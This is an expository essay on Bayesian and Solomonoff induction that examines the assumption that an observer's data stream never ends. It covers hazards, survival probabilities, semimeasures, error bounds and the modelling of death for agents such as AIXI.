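# Modelling an observer as living forever in Bayesian induction, and the cost of predicting one's own end time

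## What does it mean to model an observer as receiving an endless stream of data?

Bayesian induction is a formal method for predicting future observations from past ones. A reasoner starts with several hypotheses and a degree of belief in each, adjusts those beliefs as observations come in, and predicts the next observation by averaging over the hypotheses' predictions. Theories of this kind usually treat the observations as an endless sequence, although every real observer, whether a person or a robot, receives only finitely many. The assumption is convenient and often harmless, but taken literally it means the reasoner is certain that another observation will come, whatever has happened so far. A reasoner that gives up this certainty has to predict when its own observations will stop, which is difficult and has drawbacks of its own.

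### Sequential prediction

An observer receives one observation at each time step, and a code turns each observation into a symbol. Two symbols, 0 and 1, are enough, since a long string of them can encode anything more complex. The observer's *stream* is the whole sequence of its observations. At any moment the observer has seen a finite string x, such as 1101, and wants to know the probability that the next symbol is a 1.

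The observer's only task is to predict the next item in the stream. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that any problem of inductive inference can be recast as sequence prediction. For instance, classifying objects becomes predicting the next label in a sequence that alternates objects and their labels.

A hypothesis in this setting is a rule that assigns a probability p(x) to every finite string x. The number p(x) is the probability that the stream *begins* with x, whatever follows. For a fair coin p(1) is 1/2, p(11) is 1/4, and so on. The empty string has probability 1, since every stream begins with it, and for every string x the rule must satisfy the *additivity equation*:

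p(x) = p(x0) + p(x1)

Here x0 means x followed by a 0, and x1 means x followed by a 1. Given x, the probability that the next symbol is 1 is then p(x1)/p(x).

Usually the observer does not know which hypothesis is right, so it gives each one a prior weight, with the weights summing to 1, and uses the weighted average of the hypotheses as its own p. When a symbol arrives, the observer applies Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis had given the symbol, then rescales the weights to sum to 1 again.

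Suppose the stream records the tosses of a coin, and the observer considers two hypotheses. The chance of a 1 at every toss is 0.5 under the first and 0.9 under the second. Each hypothesis starts with weight 0.5, and the observer then sees 1, 1, 1. The probability of this string is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 under the second. Since the priors are equal, the posterior weight of the second hypothesis is 0.729/(0.125 + 0.729), or about 0.854, which leaves 0.146 for the first. The predicted probability of a 1 on the fourth toss is therefore 0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5, or about 0.841.

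| Data so far | Weight of the 0.9 hypothesis | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.643 | 0.757 |
| 1, 1 | 0.764 | 0.806 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.854 | 0.841 |

The division rule gives the same result without reweighting. The averaged p assigns 111 a probability of 0.427 and 1111 a probability of 0.3593, and 0.3593/0.427 is 0.841.

### Where the infinity enters

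The additivity equation introduces the assumption that the data stream is endless, even though the longest string in this calculation has four symbols and no observer ever holds more than a finite string.

The averaged p gives the string 111 a probability of 0.427. It gives 0.3593 to 1111 and 0.0677 to 1110, which add up to exactly 0.427, so no probability is left for the case in which three 1s arrive and no fourth toss ever takes place. The same is true of every other string. The probabilities of all strings of length n therefore sum to 1 for every n. This means the observer is certain of receiving at least n observations, however large n is, and so gives probability 1 to a stream that never stops.

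It is easy to miss that the complete outcomes are infinite sequences, because p is defined entirely on finite strings. Yudkowsky (2021), in *A Semitechnical Introductory Dialogue on Solomonoff Induction*, remarks that a program for predicting the next bit corresponds to a probability distribution over infinite sequences, and a reader asked in the comments whether he meant finite ones. An example from the dialogue shows why the sequences must be infinite. It lists the probabilities that Laplace's rule of succession, a classic formula for a coin of unknown bias, gives to short strings: 1/2 for 0, 1/3 for 00, 1/6 for 01, 1/4 for 000, 1/12 for 001. The probabilities of all strings of any given length add up to 1, so the total over all finite strings is infinite, and the strings cannot be mutually exclusive outcomes. Each number is the probability that an infinite sequence begins with that string.

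In an *endless-stream model*, every hypothesis gives probability 1 to another observation always arriving. In a *finite-stream model*, the hypotheses also give probabilities for when the stream stops. Theorists mostly choose endless-stream models because they are mathematically convenient and make it possible to prove theorems about long-run learning.

### Solomonoff induction

The coin example took its two hypotheses and their equal weights as given. A general theory of induction has to supply both. In the best-known attempt, published in 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed admitting every hypothesis that a computer program can express and giving more weight to those with shorter programs.

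We can picture the weighting as a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, reading its program from a tape of fair coin flips. The chance that the first 20 flips match a particular 20-bit program is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. For a 30-bit program it is about one in a billion. The *universal prior* of a string x is the probability that this machine prints something beginning with x. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) illustrates the effect with the sequence 011011011011011. Very short programs print 011 over and over, so they continue the sequence with a 0. Other programs print the same fifteen symbols and then switch to something else, but they typically need extra bits to specify where to switch and to what. They therefore carry less weight, and the next symbol is probably a 0.

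The theory then works as in the coin example, but with infinitely many hypotheses instead of two. Its main attraction is a guaranteed limit on total prediction error. The limit depends on K, the description length of the process that actually generates the data, meaning the number of bits in the shortest program for it. Rathmanner and Hutter take the squared distance between the predicted and true probabilities at each step and show that its expected sum over the infinite future is at most K × ln 2. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the limit is about 693. The observer doesn't need to know in advance which process it faces.

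Solomonoff induction has well-known limitations. Different universal computers yield different priors, and for any particular string the difference can be large. No program can carry out the method, either. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a short version of an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. If some program could learn to predict every computable sequence, a second program could run it at each step and print whichever symbol it gave a probability of 0.5 or less. The result would be a computable sequence that the first program never learns to predict correctly. Solomonoff induction is therefore an ideal against which to measure practical methods.

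Some programs print x and then nothing more, so they count towards the probability of x but not towards that of x0 or x1. The universal prior in its usual form therefore violates the additivity equation, and mathematicians call a function that may fall short in this way a semimeasure. Sterkenburg notes that Solomonoff also described a version that averages only over computable hypotheses that obey the equation. That version is strictly an endless-stream model.

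### What counts as the stream

In this theory, the stream is meant to contain everything the observer senses, not just the data relevant to one question, such as a 1 for each day on which the sun rose. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an enthusiast for Solomonoff induction insists that the stream contains all the sensory data a person has received over a lifetime, starting with the darkness of the womb. He argues that nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. When asked about the chance that Canada will invade the United States, he wants to include every pixel of blue sky, in case one of them showed a Canadian warplane.

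The dialogue estimates how much data a robot would receive over its lifetime. If its camera takes 60 frames a second, at 1920 by 1080 pixels and 32 bits per pixel, the robot receives about 66 million bits per frame and about 4 billion per second. If it runs for eighty years, its stream is a finite string of about 10^19 bits.

The stream also includes the gaps between events. Machinelearning's wiki page *Abstracting sensory data in Solomonoff induction* considers a device that prints 1, 2, 3, 4 at once and then takes an hour to print 5. An observer who sits through that hour receives 1, 2, 3, 4, then a long run of blanks, then 5. A blank is an observation like any other, so an observer's stream continues even in a dark and silent room. It ends only when no further symbol arrives, not even a blank.

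### End time, hazard and survival probability

An observer's *end time* T is the number of observations it receives before its stream stops. T can be zero, any positive whole number, or infinite if the stream never stops.

The *hazard* at step t, written h(t), is the probability that observation t never arrives, given that the first t − 1 did. For an observer that has received 50 observations, h(51) is the probability that there will not be another.

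The *survival probability* S(n) is the probability that at least n observations arrive. To get that far the observer must come through each of the first n steps, so

S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n))

and the probability that the stream stops after exactly n observations is S(n) × h(n + 1).

If the hazard is 0.01 at every step, S(n) is 0.99^n. The chance of receiving at least 69 observations is just under one half, the chance of receiving at least 100 is about 37%, and the average end time is 99. An endless-stream model is the special case in which every hazard is 0 and every S(n) is 1.

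An observer can face a positive hazard at every step and still have a chance of living forever. Suppose the hazard is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third, and in general 1/(n+1)² at step n. Then S(n) never drops below one half, so the stream has an even chance of going on forever. The stream is certain to stop only if S(n) shrinks to zero, which requires either that some hazard equals 1 or that the hazards add up to infinity. Assuming that every observer's data eventually runs out therefore constrains the whole series of hazards.

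Suppose the observer who has seen 1, 1, 1 puts the hazard for the fourth toss at 0.01 whichever coin it faces. It now has three possibilities instead of two: a 1 arrives (about 0.833), a 0 arrives (about 0.157), or nothing arrives (0.01). The arithmetic is trivial, but the 0.01 is hard to justify. Three tosses give the observer decent evidence about the bias of a coin, but on the face of it very little about when the tosses, or the observer, will come to an end.

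Neither of the original hypotheses helps here. Rathmanner and Hutter distinguish complete hypotheses, which fix the probability of every string, from partial ones, which represent a set of complete hypotheses and so leave those probabilities undefined. "The chance of a 1 is 0.9" is a complete hypothesis only if the stream is endless. If the stream can stop, the hypothesis is partial because it is compatible with any series of hazards (the chances of stopping at each step), and we can't apply Bayes' rule until we specify them.

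Ordinary questions about the world have the same gap. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the enthusiast's sceptical companion translates the question about Canada into one about the stream, asking how probable it is that the observer will see a headline announcing the invasion in the next 300 million seconds (about nine and a half years). The enthusiast agrees at once. The translation is fair for an endless stream, but a ninety-year-old observer might well die before seeing the headline, even if the invasion happens within that time.

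The sceptic later comes close to this point. She complains that the theory puts the reasoner behind a wall through which observations occasionally arrive, as if it were not part of the world it reasons about. Then she asks whether an agent using Solomonoff induction could correctly predict that dropping an anvil on its own head would end its "sequence of sensory observations". The dialogue breaks off without an answer. The problem does not depend on the anvil or on Solomonoff's choice of prior. Any mortal observer that drops the assumption of an endless stream has to predict its own end time from a record in which the next observation has always arrived.

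## Why do theorists assume that the stream never ends?

Ray Solomonoff's descriptions of his problem do not require the data to go on forever. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, he put the task to the computer scientist John McCarthy in the 1950s as "given an initial segment of a sequence, predict its continuation". In the abstract of his founding paper, *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (1964), he describes extrapolating "a very long sequence of symbols" and says that almost all problems of induction fit this form. In *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction* (2003), Solomonoff adds up his method's errors over the first n symbols, for any n. He gives no reason in that paper for preferring infinite sequences, and he also treats collections of finite strings, where the method must predict the mark that closes each string as well.

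Later writers put the infinite sequence into their definitions. Sterkenburg defines probabilities over infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, and remarks that the learning problem changes if the outcomes may stop arriving. Zimmermann and Cremers, in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, count a program as the generator of a possible world only if it prints an infinite stream of bits. But Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, allow both finite and infinite sequences. These writers treat the choice as part of the set-up, so its justification has to be its usefulness in the mathematics.

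### What "infinite" can mean

The word "infinite" covers three different assumptions, and an argument for one need not support the others. A model may have an *open horizon*, meaning that it sets no last step, so another observation is always possible. It may go further and assume *zero hazard*, meaning that another observation is always certain. Someone applying the theory may also assume a *long life*, meaning that the observer will in fact receive enough data for long-run theorems to be useful to it.

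An endless-stream model assumes zero hazard and therefore an open horizon, but an open horizon doesn't require zero hazard. An observer that faces a hazard of 0.01 at every step is certain to stop eventually, yet its horizon is open because, for every n, it has a nonzero chance of receiving at least n observations. These assumptions describe what the observer believes, and its actual life can be shorter or longer than it expects. For example, a reasoner can give probability 1 to an endless stream and receive only twelve observations.

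No real observer has zero hazard. An argument for infinite sequences that needs only an open horizon gives no reason to assume zero hazard.

### One measure for forecasts of every length

A probability distribution over infinite sequences looks like a much bigger object than any observer needs. A theorem of the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov explains why theorists don't mind this. Suppose an observer has a table of probabilities for the two strings of length 1, another for the four strings of length 2, and so on for every length. The tables agree with one another if each string's probability equals the sum of the probabilities of its two extensions in the next table. This is the additivity equation again. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, if the tables agree, there is exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences that matches them all. (A measure here is an assignment of probabilities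 to sets of sequences, such as the set of all sequences that begin with 1101.)

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, states the result for binary sequences in a form that carries the name of Constantin Carathéodory.

Laplace's rule of succession, for example, gives a string of n zeros the probability 1/(n+1). No finite table has an entry for the event that the stream consists of 0s forever, but that event can't be more probable than a start of n zeros. Its probability is therefore at most 1/(n+1) for every n, so it must be 0. The measure on infinite sequences thus includes probabilities for events that no observer could ever verify, but the finite tables already determine all of them. The measure adds no new forecasts, in the sense that any bet someone could settle after finitely many observations has the same odds as before.

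Kolmogorov's theorem justifies using infinite sequences for an observer whose probability tables agree, but it doesn't show that the tables should agree. If the hazard is 0.01 at every step, the probabilities in the table for length n sum to 0.99^n. Each string's extensions together have only 99% of its probability, so the theorem doesn't apply to these tables. It does apply if the model marks the end of the stream with an extra symbol in the sequence. An infinite sequence can therefore describe a mortal observer, and the theorem is no argument for assuming zero hazard.

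An open horizon is attractive because an observer whose probability tables stop at length 100 has assigned no probabilities to the 101st symbol. Usually infinitely many measures on endless sequences fit such tables, but for some sets of beliefs, none of the measures that fit also preserves the beliefs' symmetry.

### Leaving out the last step

A modeller could avoid an infinite stream by choosing a last step N, but nothing in an ordinary prediction problem determines N, and the choice can affect predictions long before step N.

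Suppose an observer believes that its stream has N symbols and contains exactly one 1, which is equally likely to be in any position. It has seen nine 0s. If N is 10, the observer is certain that the next symbol is the 1. If N is 1,000, the chance is 1 in 991. The observer has the same data and the same kind of belief in both cases, so its forecast depends almost entirely on N, which the modeller picked for convenience.

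With a single measure on infinite sequences, the forecast for the tenth symbol is the same whether the modeller is interested in 10 steps or 1,000, because the probabilities for short strings are sums of the probabilities for longer ones.

Sunehag and Hutter show how such a measure can be built from finite horizons. They fix a horizon of h symbols, take all the programs that print at least h symbols, and give each string of length h the combined weight of the programs whose output begins with it. They do this for every h and recover the universal prior over finite strings. A principle of time consistency then connects the horizons. Suppose an agent's best guess for the next three symbols is 101, and the next symbol is 1. If the agent's aims have not changed, its best guess for the two symbols after that must be 01. Sunehag and Hutter use this principle to derive the usual update rule, in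 which the agent discards the strings that the data contradict and keeps the relative weights of the rest.

Their construction admits programs that stop, however, and with such programs the choice of horizon can matter after all. Consider an observer with only three programs on its list:

| Program | Weight | Counts at horizon 1 | Counts at horizon 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| prints a single 1 and stops | 1/4 | yes | no |
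| prints 1s forever | 1/4 | yes | yes |
| prints 0s forever | 1/2 | yes | yes |

At horizon 1, the first symbol is a 1 with probability 1/2. At horizon 2, the observer no longer counts the program that stops. If it rescales the remaining weights, the probability that the first symbol is a 1 falls to (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. The observer has changed its forecast of the first symbol only because it looked one step further ahead.

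The forecast changed because the longer horizon excluded the streams that end early. Assuming zero hazard, so that every program runs forever, would prevent this, but I think that assumption is stronger than the problem requires. An observer that keeps "a 1 and then nothing" among its possible outcomes gives a first 1 the probability 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2 at either horizon. Steady predictions require including every possible continuation of the stream, as well as every point where it could stop.

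Requiring programs that never stop also creates a practical problem. Zimmermann and Cremers point out that no general procedure can decide whether a given program will print an infinite stream. A computable method must either use only a list of programs known to print forever, which may leave out good ones, or allow programs that may stop printing.

The horizon-free argument therefore supports an open horizon and leaves the hazard unsettled. (Horizons cause more trouble when an agent has to choose actions for the sake of future rewards.)

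### Predicting one symbol at a time

The observer may not need to consider the distant future. Sterkenburg sets up the basic problem as a series of one-step predictions. Because the observer doesn't know which string will be its last, its rule must give a prediction for strings of every length, but it never has to predict more than one step ahead.

A one-step rule still implies forecasts at any distance, which Zimmermann and Cremers show how to extract by feeding the rule its own predictions. For example, after seeing 1, 1, 1, the observer with two hypotheses about a coin, 0.5 and 0.9, gives the next symbol a 0.841 chance of being a 1. If that 1 arrives, the chance of another is 0.865, so the probability that the next two symbols are both 1s is 0.841 × 0.865, or about 0.728. Further multiplication gives a probability for every string of every length. These probabilities are consistent across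 lengths because the rule's probabilities for 0 and 1 always sum to 1, so by Kolmogorov's theorem they determine a measure on infinite sequences. A rule that predicts only the next symbol therefore defines a model of an endless stream.

We can avoid this by reading 0.841 as the probability that the next symbol is a 1 *if there is a next symbol*. This reading is compatible with any hazard, provided the hazard is the same under both hypotheses. The observer can then predict what the next symbol would be without estimating whether the stream will continue.

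The two readings give increasingly different probabilities as the observer multiplies predictions over more symbols. With a hazard of 0.01 per symbol, the probability of actually receiving two more 1s is 0.728 × 0.99², or about 0.714, which is a small correction. For a particular string of 69 further symbols, the hazard halves the probability. An observer that predicts only the next symbol can often ignore the hazard. That is a good reason to leave it out of some calculations, but not to think it is zero.

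### Solomonoff's error bound

Theorists assume an infinite stream because it makes the mathematics tidier and lets them prove that a method will learn. The best-known result of this kind for Solomonoff induction is an upper bound on its total error.

Suppose a computable random process generates binary data. At each step t, let p(t) be the true probability that the next symbol is a 1, given the data so far, and let q(t) be the probability that Solomonoff induction predicts. The squared error is (q(t) − p(t))². Solomonoff shows that, for any n,

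expected sum of the first n squared errors ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K

where K is the description length of the true process. This is half of the K × ln 2 that Rathmanner and Hutter give, because Solomonoff counts only the error in the probability of a 1. In binary data the error in the probability of a 0 has the same size, so counting both doubles the total.

The proof begins with the fact that the true process is one of the hypotheses in the mixture. Its weight is about 2^−K, so the mixture gives every string at least that fraction of the probability that the true process gives it. If M(x) is the mixture's probability for a string x and μ(x) is the true one, then

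M(x) ≥ 2^−K × μ(x)

Hutter (2000), in *Error Bounds for Universal Solomonoff Sequence Prediction*, states this inequality for every computable distribution, up to a constant factor. Taking logarithms turns it into

ln(μ(x)/M(x)) ≤ K × ln 2

The ratio μ(x)/M(x) is a product of one-step ratios, one for each symbol in x, so its logarithm is a sum with one term per symbol. Averaged over the data that the true process could produce, each term is at least twice the squared error at that step, by Pinsker's inequality. The expected total of the squared errors is therefore at most (K × ln 2)/2, which is the bound.

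The argument never uses a symbol after the nth. The bound on the infinite sum follows from the finite result because the right-hand side doesn't grow with n. Nobody has to know n beforehand. If the stream breaks off at a random moment, the sum only loses terms, and since squared errors are never negative, losing terms can't increase it.

A short life can even improve the guarantee. K counts the bits needed to describe the whole process, including what it would have done after the observer's last observation. But an observer that receives n symbols would make the same errors under any other process with the same probabilities for those n symbols, so we can replace K by the length of the shortest description of any such process. Solomonoff discusses a system that answers questions about algebra until its errors are small and then faces questions about linguistics. A process that covers both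 subjects takes far more bits to describe than one that covers only algebra, and the larger K allows more errors. If the observer's data stop before the first linguistics question, the smaller K applies.

### How long a life the bound requires

If the true process takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total expected squared error is at most 10,000 × 0.6931/2, or about 3,466, however long the observer lives. The bound on the average error per observation therefore tightens as the number of observations grows.

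| Observations received | Limit on the average squared error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0035 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000035 |

For a life of 1,000 observations the bound is uninformative, because a squared error can never exceed 1. At 10,000 observations it is still weaker than the guarantee from ignoring the data and always answering 0.5, which keeps every squared error at or below 0.25. The bound drops below 0.25 only after about 13,900 observations. For a life of a billion observations, the average squared error is below 0.000004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.002 in the predicted probability.

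A predictor can have a low average error and still make errors that matter. The bound limits the total error but not when the errors occur. A fixed total forces the errors to shrink faster than 1/n on the whole, as Solomonoff notes, but a few large ones may still come late. The robot with the camera in Yudkowsky's dialogue receives a billion bits in a quarter of a second, and most of them are presumably easy to predict from the previous frame. An error allowance of 3,466 is tiny compared with a billion bits, but the robot could stay within it and still get a few thousand important bits badly wrong.

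Sterkenburg presents another guarantee for finite data, which doesn't assume that any true process exists. The guarantee concerns log loss, which at each step is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that arrived. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is in bits. On every finite string, the total loss of a Bayesian mixture exceeds that of any hypothesis in the mixture by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's prior weight.

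The coin observer gave each of its two hypotheses a weight of 0.5, so its log loss can never exceed that of the better one by more than 1 bit. The mixture gives the string 111 a probability of 0.427 and the 0.9 hypothesis gives it 0.729, a difference in log loss of about 0.77 bits. For a hypothesis with weight 2^−K, the difference is at most K bits. This bound holds for each string separately, so it applies to exactly the data an observer received, whenever the data stopped.

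Both guarantees need an open horizon, because a method built for 1,000 steps might be of no use at step 1,001. They are useful only if the observer lives long enough relative to K, but neither requires the hazard to be zero.

### Success after death

Other theorems in the field concern only the limit of infinite data. They face the objection that an observer gains nothing if its predictions become accurate only after it has died.

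Belot studies methods that guess each symbol of an infinite binary sequence before seeing it. By his strictest standard, a method learns a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point onwards, however late that point comes. A method that got the first 10^20 symbols wrong and every later one right would count as a success. The robot with the camera receives only about 10^19 bits in its eighty years, so it would never see this method make a correct guess.

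Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* is about what computers can learn, not what mortals can, but one of its examples shows that some learning methods do have this delay. The example is a program, due to Karlis Podnieks, that learns every computable sequence in the weaker sense that the share of symbols it fails to predict tends to zero. The program works from a numbered list of all Turing machines (simple idealised computers). After n symbols, it searches the machines numbered up to log₂ n for one that reproduces the data and also gives a next symbol, and it predicts that symbol. If the data come from machine number N, the program may make no prediction until 2^N symbols have arrived. For machine number 64 that is about 1.8 × 10^19 symbols, more than the robot's lifetime supply, and 64 is very near the start of a list that includes every possible program.

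Failure in the limit can be equally uninformative. Belot also considers a sequence that is all 0s except at positions 1, 10, 100 and so on, and a method that always predicts 0. The method never stops making mistakes, so by the strict standard it does not learn the sequence, but it makes only ten mistakes in a life of a billion observations. Belot's main results show that for any method the cases of failure are, in a precise topological sense, incomparably more common than the cases of success. These results concern unlimited data, so a mortal observer might still do well on a sequence that the method fails to learn, or badly on one that it learns.

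Some limit theorems also define success in a way that requires the hazard to be zero or close to it. Zimmermann and Cremers call a stream learnable if, after enough data, the learner gives the correct next k symbols a probability as close to 1 as we like, for every k at once. An observer that knows the pattern perfectly but faces a hazard of 0.01 at every step gives the next k symbols a probability of 0.99^k of arriving, which shrinks towards zero as k grows. It can't meet the standard for any stream, and neither can any other observer that is sure to stop eventually.

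An observer with some chance of living forever may be able to meet the standard. If the hazard at step n is 1/(n+1)², an observer that has received 99 observations has a 100/101 chance of never stopping, and this chance approaches 1 as it survives longer. So the hazard doesn't have to be zero, but the hazards over all steps must add up to a finite total, and few people would claim that they do for a human being or a robot.

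Defenders of Solomonoff induction can answer the objection about death with the finite-time bounds. Belot himself observes that work on Solomonoff induction judges methods by average or expected performance rather than by his criteria, and Solomonoff's bound applies to every finite life. This answer is convincing for an observer that receives a billion symbols from a 10,000-bit process. For one that receives only 1,000 symbols from the same process, the bound still holds but is too weak to be informative, and assuming an endless stream would not give the observer more data.

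## How can a model represent a stream that stops?

Theorists represent a finite life in two ways. They can add a symbol that marks the end of the data and then repeats forever, which keeps every sequence infinite. Or they can let the probabilities of a string's continuations sum to less than the probability of the string itself. Both methods describe the same beliefs, and a single subtraction converts one into the other.

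### An end symbol that repeats forever

Consider a fair coin with a hazard of 0.1 at every step. The stream stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise the coin lands as usual, so a 0 and a 1 each have probability 0.45. To write this as a model of infinite sequences, we add an end symbol, #, with two rules. A # can follow any string of 0s and 1s, and after a # the next symbol is always another #. A life that consists of 1, 1, 0 and nothing more becomes 110#####…

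Unlike a blank, a # means that no observation arrives, so it appears in the model's sequences but never in the data the observer learns from.

A particular string x of n tosses has probability p(x) = 0.45^n, and the stream stops exactly at x with probability 0.1 × 0.45^n. For 110 these are about 0.0911 and 0.0091. There are 2^n strings of length n, so the probability of receiving exactly n observations is 2^n × 0.1 × 0.45^n, or 0.1 × 0.9^n. The sum over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on is

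0.1 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 × 10 = 1

The stopping probabilities therefore account for everything, and this stream is certain to end.

With the extra symbol, the additivity equation has three terms on the right:

p(x) = p(x0) + p(x1) + p(x#)

The model's probability for every finite string equals the sum of its probabilities for that string followed by 0, 1 or #. By Kolmogorov's extension theorem, exactly one measure on infinite sequences of these symbols gives every finite string the same probability as the model.

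We could even do without the third symbol by using two bits per time step. The first bit is 1 if an observation arrives, and the second is the observation. The life 1, 1, 0 becomes 11 11 10, followed by 0s forever. Until the stream stops, the first bit of each pair is 1 with probability 0.9 and the second is a fair coin flip. So an ordinary model of endless binary sequences can describe an observer that is certain to die.

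### Probabilities that sum to less than the whole

The other method drops the # and keeps only the probabilities of real strings. For the coin with hazard 0.1, p(x0) + p(x1) is then only 0.9 × p(x), and the remaining tenth is missing. This makes p a *semimeasure*, which gives the empty string at most 1 and for every string x satisfies

p(x) ≥ p(x0) + p(x1)

If the two sides are equal everywhere and the empty string has probability 1, the semimeasure is an ordinary probability measure and describes an endless stream.

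The missing probability is the *semimeasure loss*. Two papers central to the debate about its meaning define it differently. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines it as p(x) − p(x0) − p(x1), the probability, judged from the start, that the stream is x and nothing more. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) defines it as 1 minus the sum of the next-step predictions, the probability that the stream stops now, given that x has arrived. Dividing the first, unconditional loss by p(x) gives the second, conditional one.

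| String x | p(x) | p(x0) + p(x1) | Unconditional loss | Conditional loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.045 | 0.1 |
| 11 | 0.2025 | 0.18225 | 0.02025 | 0.1 |

The conditional loss is the hazard. The unconditional loss shrinks as the string gets longer only because longer strings are less likely to occur, so the decline in the fourth column does not mean the observer is getting safer.

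In this example the conditional loss is the same for every string, but in other semimeasures it can depend on the string. For a robot whose sensor reports 1 when its battery is overheating, it might be 0.3 after a string that ends in 1 and 0.1 after one that ends in 0. The hazard h(t) is then the average of the conditional losses over all strings of length t − 1, weighted by the strings' probabilities. Martin and colleagues point out that every sequence of death probabilities has a semimeasure that reproduces it.

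### One measure over finite and infinite lives

To turn a semimeasure into a model with an end symbol, we assign the loss at x to the string x#. To go back, we delete every entry that contains a #. Wyeth and Hutter prove a theorem that makes the match exact. If a semimeasure gives the empty string probability 1, there is exactly one probability measure P on finite and infinite sequences together for which

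p(x) = P(the stream is finite and begins with x) + P(the stream is infinite and begins with x)

A finite stream that consists of x alone counts as beginning with x, and its probability under P is the unconditional loss at x.

The end symbol explains why P is unique. A stream that begins with x must stop there, continue with a 0, or continue with a 1, so the probability of stopping at x must be p(x) − p(x0) − p(x1). When we use these amounts as the probabilities of x#, the tables for all lengths agree, and Kolmogorov's theorem gives the single measure that fits them. Wyeth and Hutter call their proof a routine application of Carathéodory's extension theorem.

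For the coin with hazard 0.1, P gives each string of length n the probability 0.1 × 0.45^n and gives the set of infinite sequences probability 0. This agrees with the formula. If x has length n, the finite streams that begin with x and continue for exactly k more symbols have a total probability of 0.45^n × 0.1 × 0.9^k, and the sum over all k is 0.45^n, which is p(x).

Wyeth and Hutter's example mixes the two kinds of life. It gives the empty string probability 1 and every nonempty string of length n probability 1/2^(n+1). The loss is 1/2 at the empty string and 0 everywhere else. The observer has an even chance of receiving nothing, and if it receives one observation, it will receive fair coin tosses forever.

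Researchers used the correspondence before this theorem. *Solomonoff Induction Violates Nicod's Criterion* (2015) defines a semimeasure as a probability measure on finite and infinite strings, and calls it a "measure" only when every finite string has probability zero. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) calls the correspondence canonical and credits a textbook for it. Wyeth and Hutter add a rigorous treatment of events that involve whole infinite sequences, which they need to calculate averages over an observer's entire future.

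The theorem shows that P is unique among measures that treat missing probability as a chance of stopping, a condition that matters for the dispute about the universal prior. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that there may be other ways to extend the same semimeasure if the missing probability means something else.

### The death state

Martin and colleagues also arrive at the end symbol, but by studying agents that act as well as predict. They focus mainly on AIXI, a theoretical agent that uses a version of Solomonoff's prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. At each step the agent acts and the environment returns a *percept*, made up of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent dies at step t if the environment returns no percept then. Because the agent is a rule that takes a history ending in a percept and gives the next action,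 it can't act again.

Another natural way to model death is as a state that the agent can enter but never leave. To connect the two, Martin and colleagues take any environment in which the percepts can stop and build a second environment from it as follows:

- They add a death percept that does not occur in the original environment, and set its reward to 0.
- Every ordinary percept keeps its original probability.
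- The death percept gets the missing probability, which is the conditional loss.
- Once the death percept has occurred, it recurs at every later step with probability 1.

The probabilities in the second environment always sum to 1, so it is a proper measure. Martin and colleagues prove that any way of choosing actions has the same expected reward in both environments. Suppose the hazard is 0.1, every ordinary percept carries a reward of 1, and the agent weights the rewards at successive steps by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. In the original environment the expected total is 0.45 + 0.45² + 0.45³ + …, or about 0.82. The sum for the second environment has an extra term for every step after death, but these terms are all 0, so the total is the same.

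The equivalence depends on the death percept having a reward of 0. If its reward were 1, the total would be 1 instead of 0.82, and the agent would lose no reward by dying. Rewards don't matter for an observer that only predicts, and in that case the death percept is the same as the #.

An infinite sequence in a theory of induction need not be unrealistic, because it can encode a finite life. The idealisation is to set the loss to zero at every string or, if the model has an end symbol, to give that symbol probability zero.

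### Normalisation

A theorist who has a semimeasure but wants a measure can *normalise* it. At each step, normalisation divides the two next-symbol predictions by their sum, so that they add up to 1. In the notation of the additivity equation, if q is the normalised version of p, then q gives the empty string probability 1 and

q(x1) = q(x) × p(x1) / (p(x0) + p(x1))

with the corresponding formula for q(x0).

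For the coin with hazard 0.1, normalisation changes each prediction to 0.45/0.9, or 0.5, which gives a fair coin that never stops. A hazard of 0.001 or 0.8 would give the same coin, so nobody can recover the hazard from the result.

The normalised predictions still hold if another symbol arrives. But if we multiply them over 20 tosses and ignore the chance that the stream stops, the resulting probability of receiving a particular string is too high by a factor of about eight.

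### Why the universal prior has a loss

We put the loss into the coin example deliberately, whereas the universal prior's loss comes from the programs it averages over.

Some of these programs print a string such as 110 and then nothing more, because they either halt or loop forever without printing again. Sterkenburg writes that the measure for the extensions "gets lost".

No algorithm can identify all of these programs in order to remove them. For any program A, we can write a second program B that runs A one step at a time and prints a 1 after each step. B stops printing if A halts and prints forever if it doesn't. An algorithm that could determine whether B prints forever would therefore also determine whether A halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. Wyeth and Hutter draw the same conclusion for probabilistic predictors. No procedure separates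 the ones with loss from the ones without, so a method that has to list its predictors must include both.

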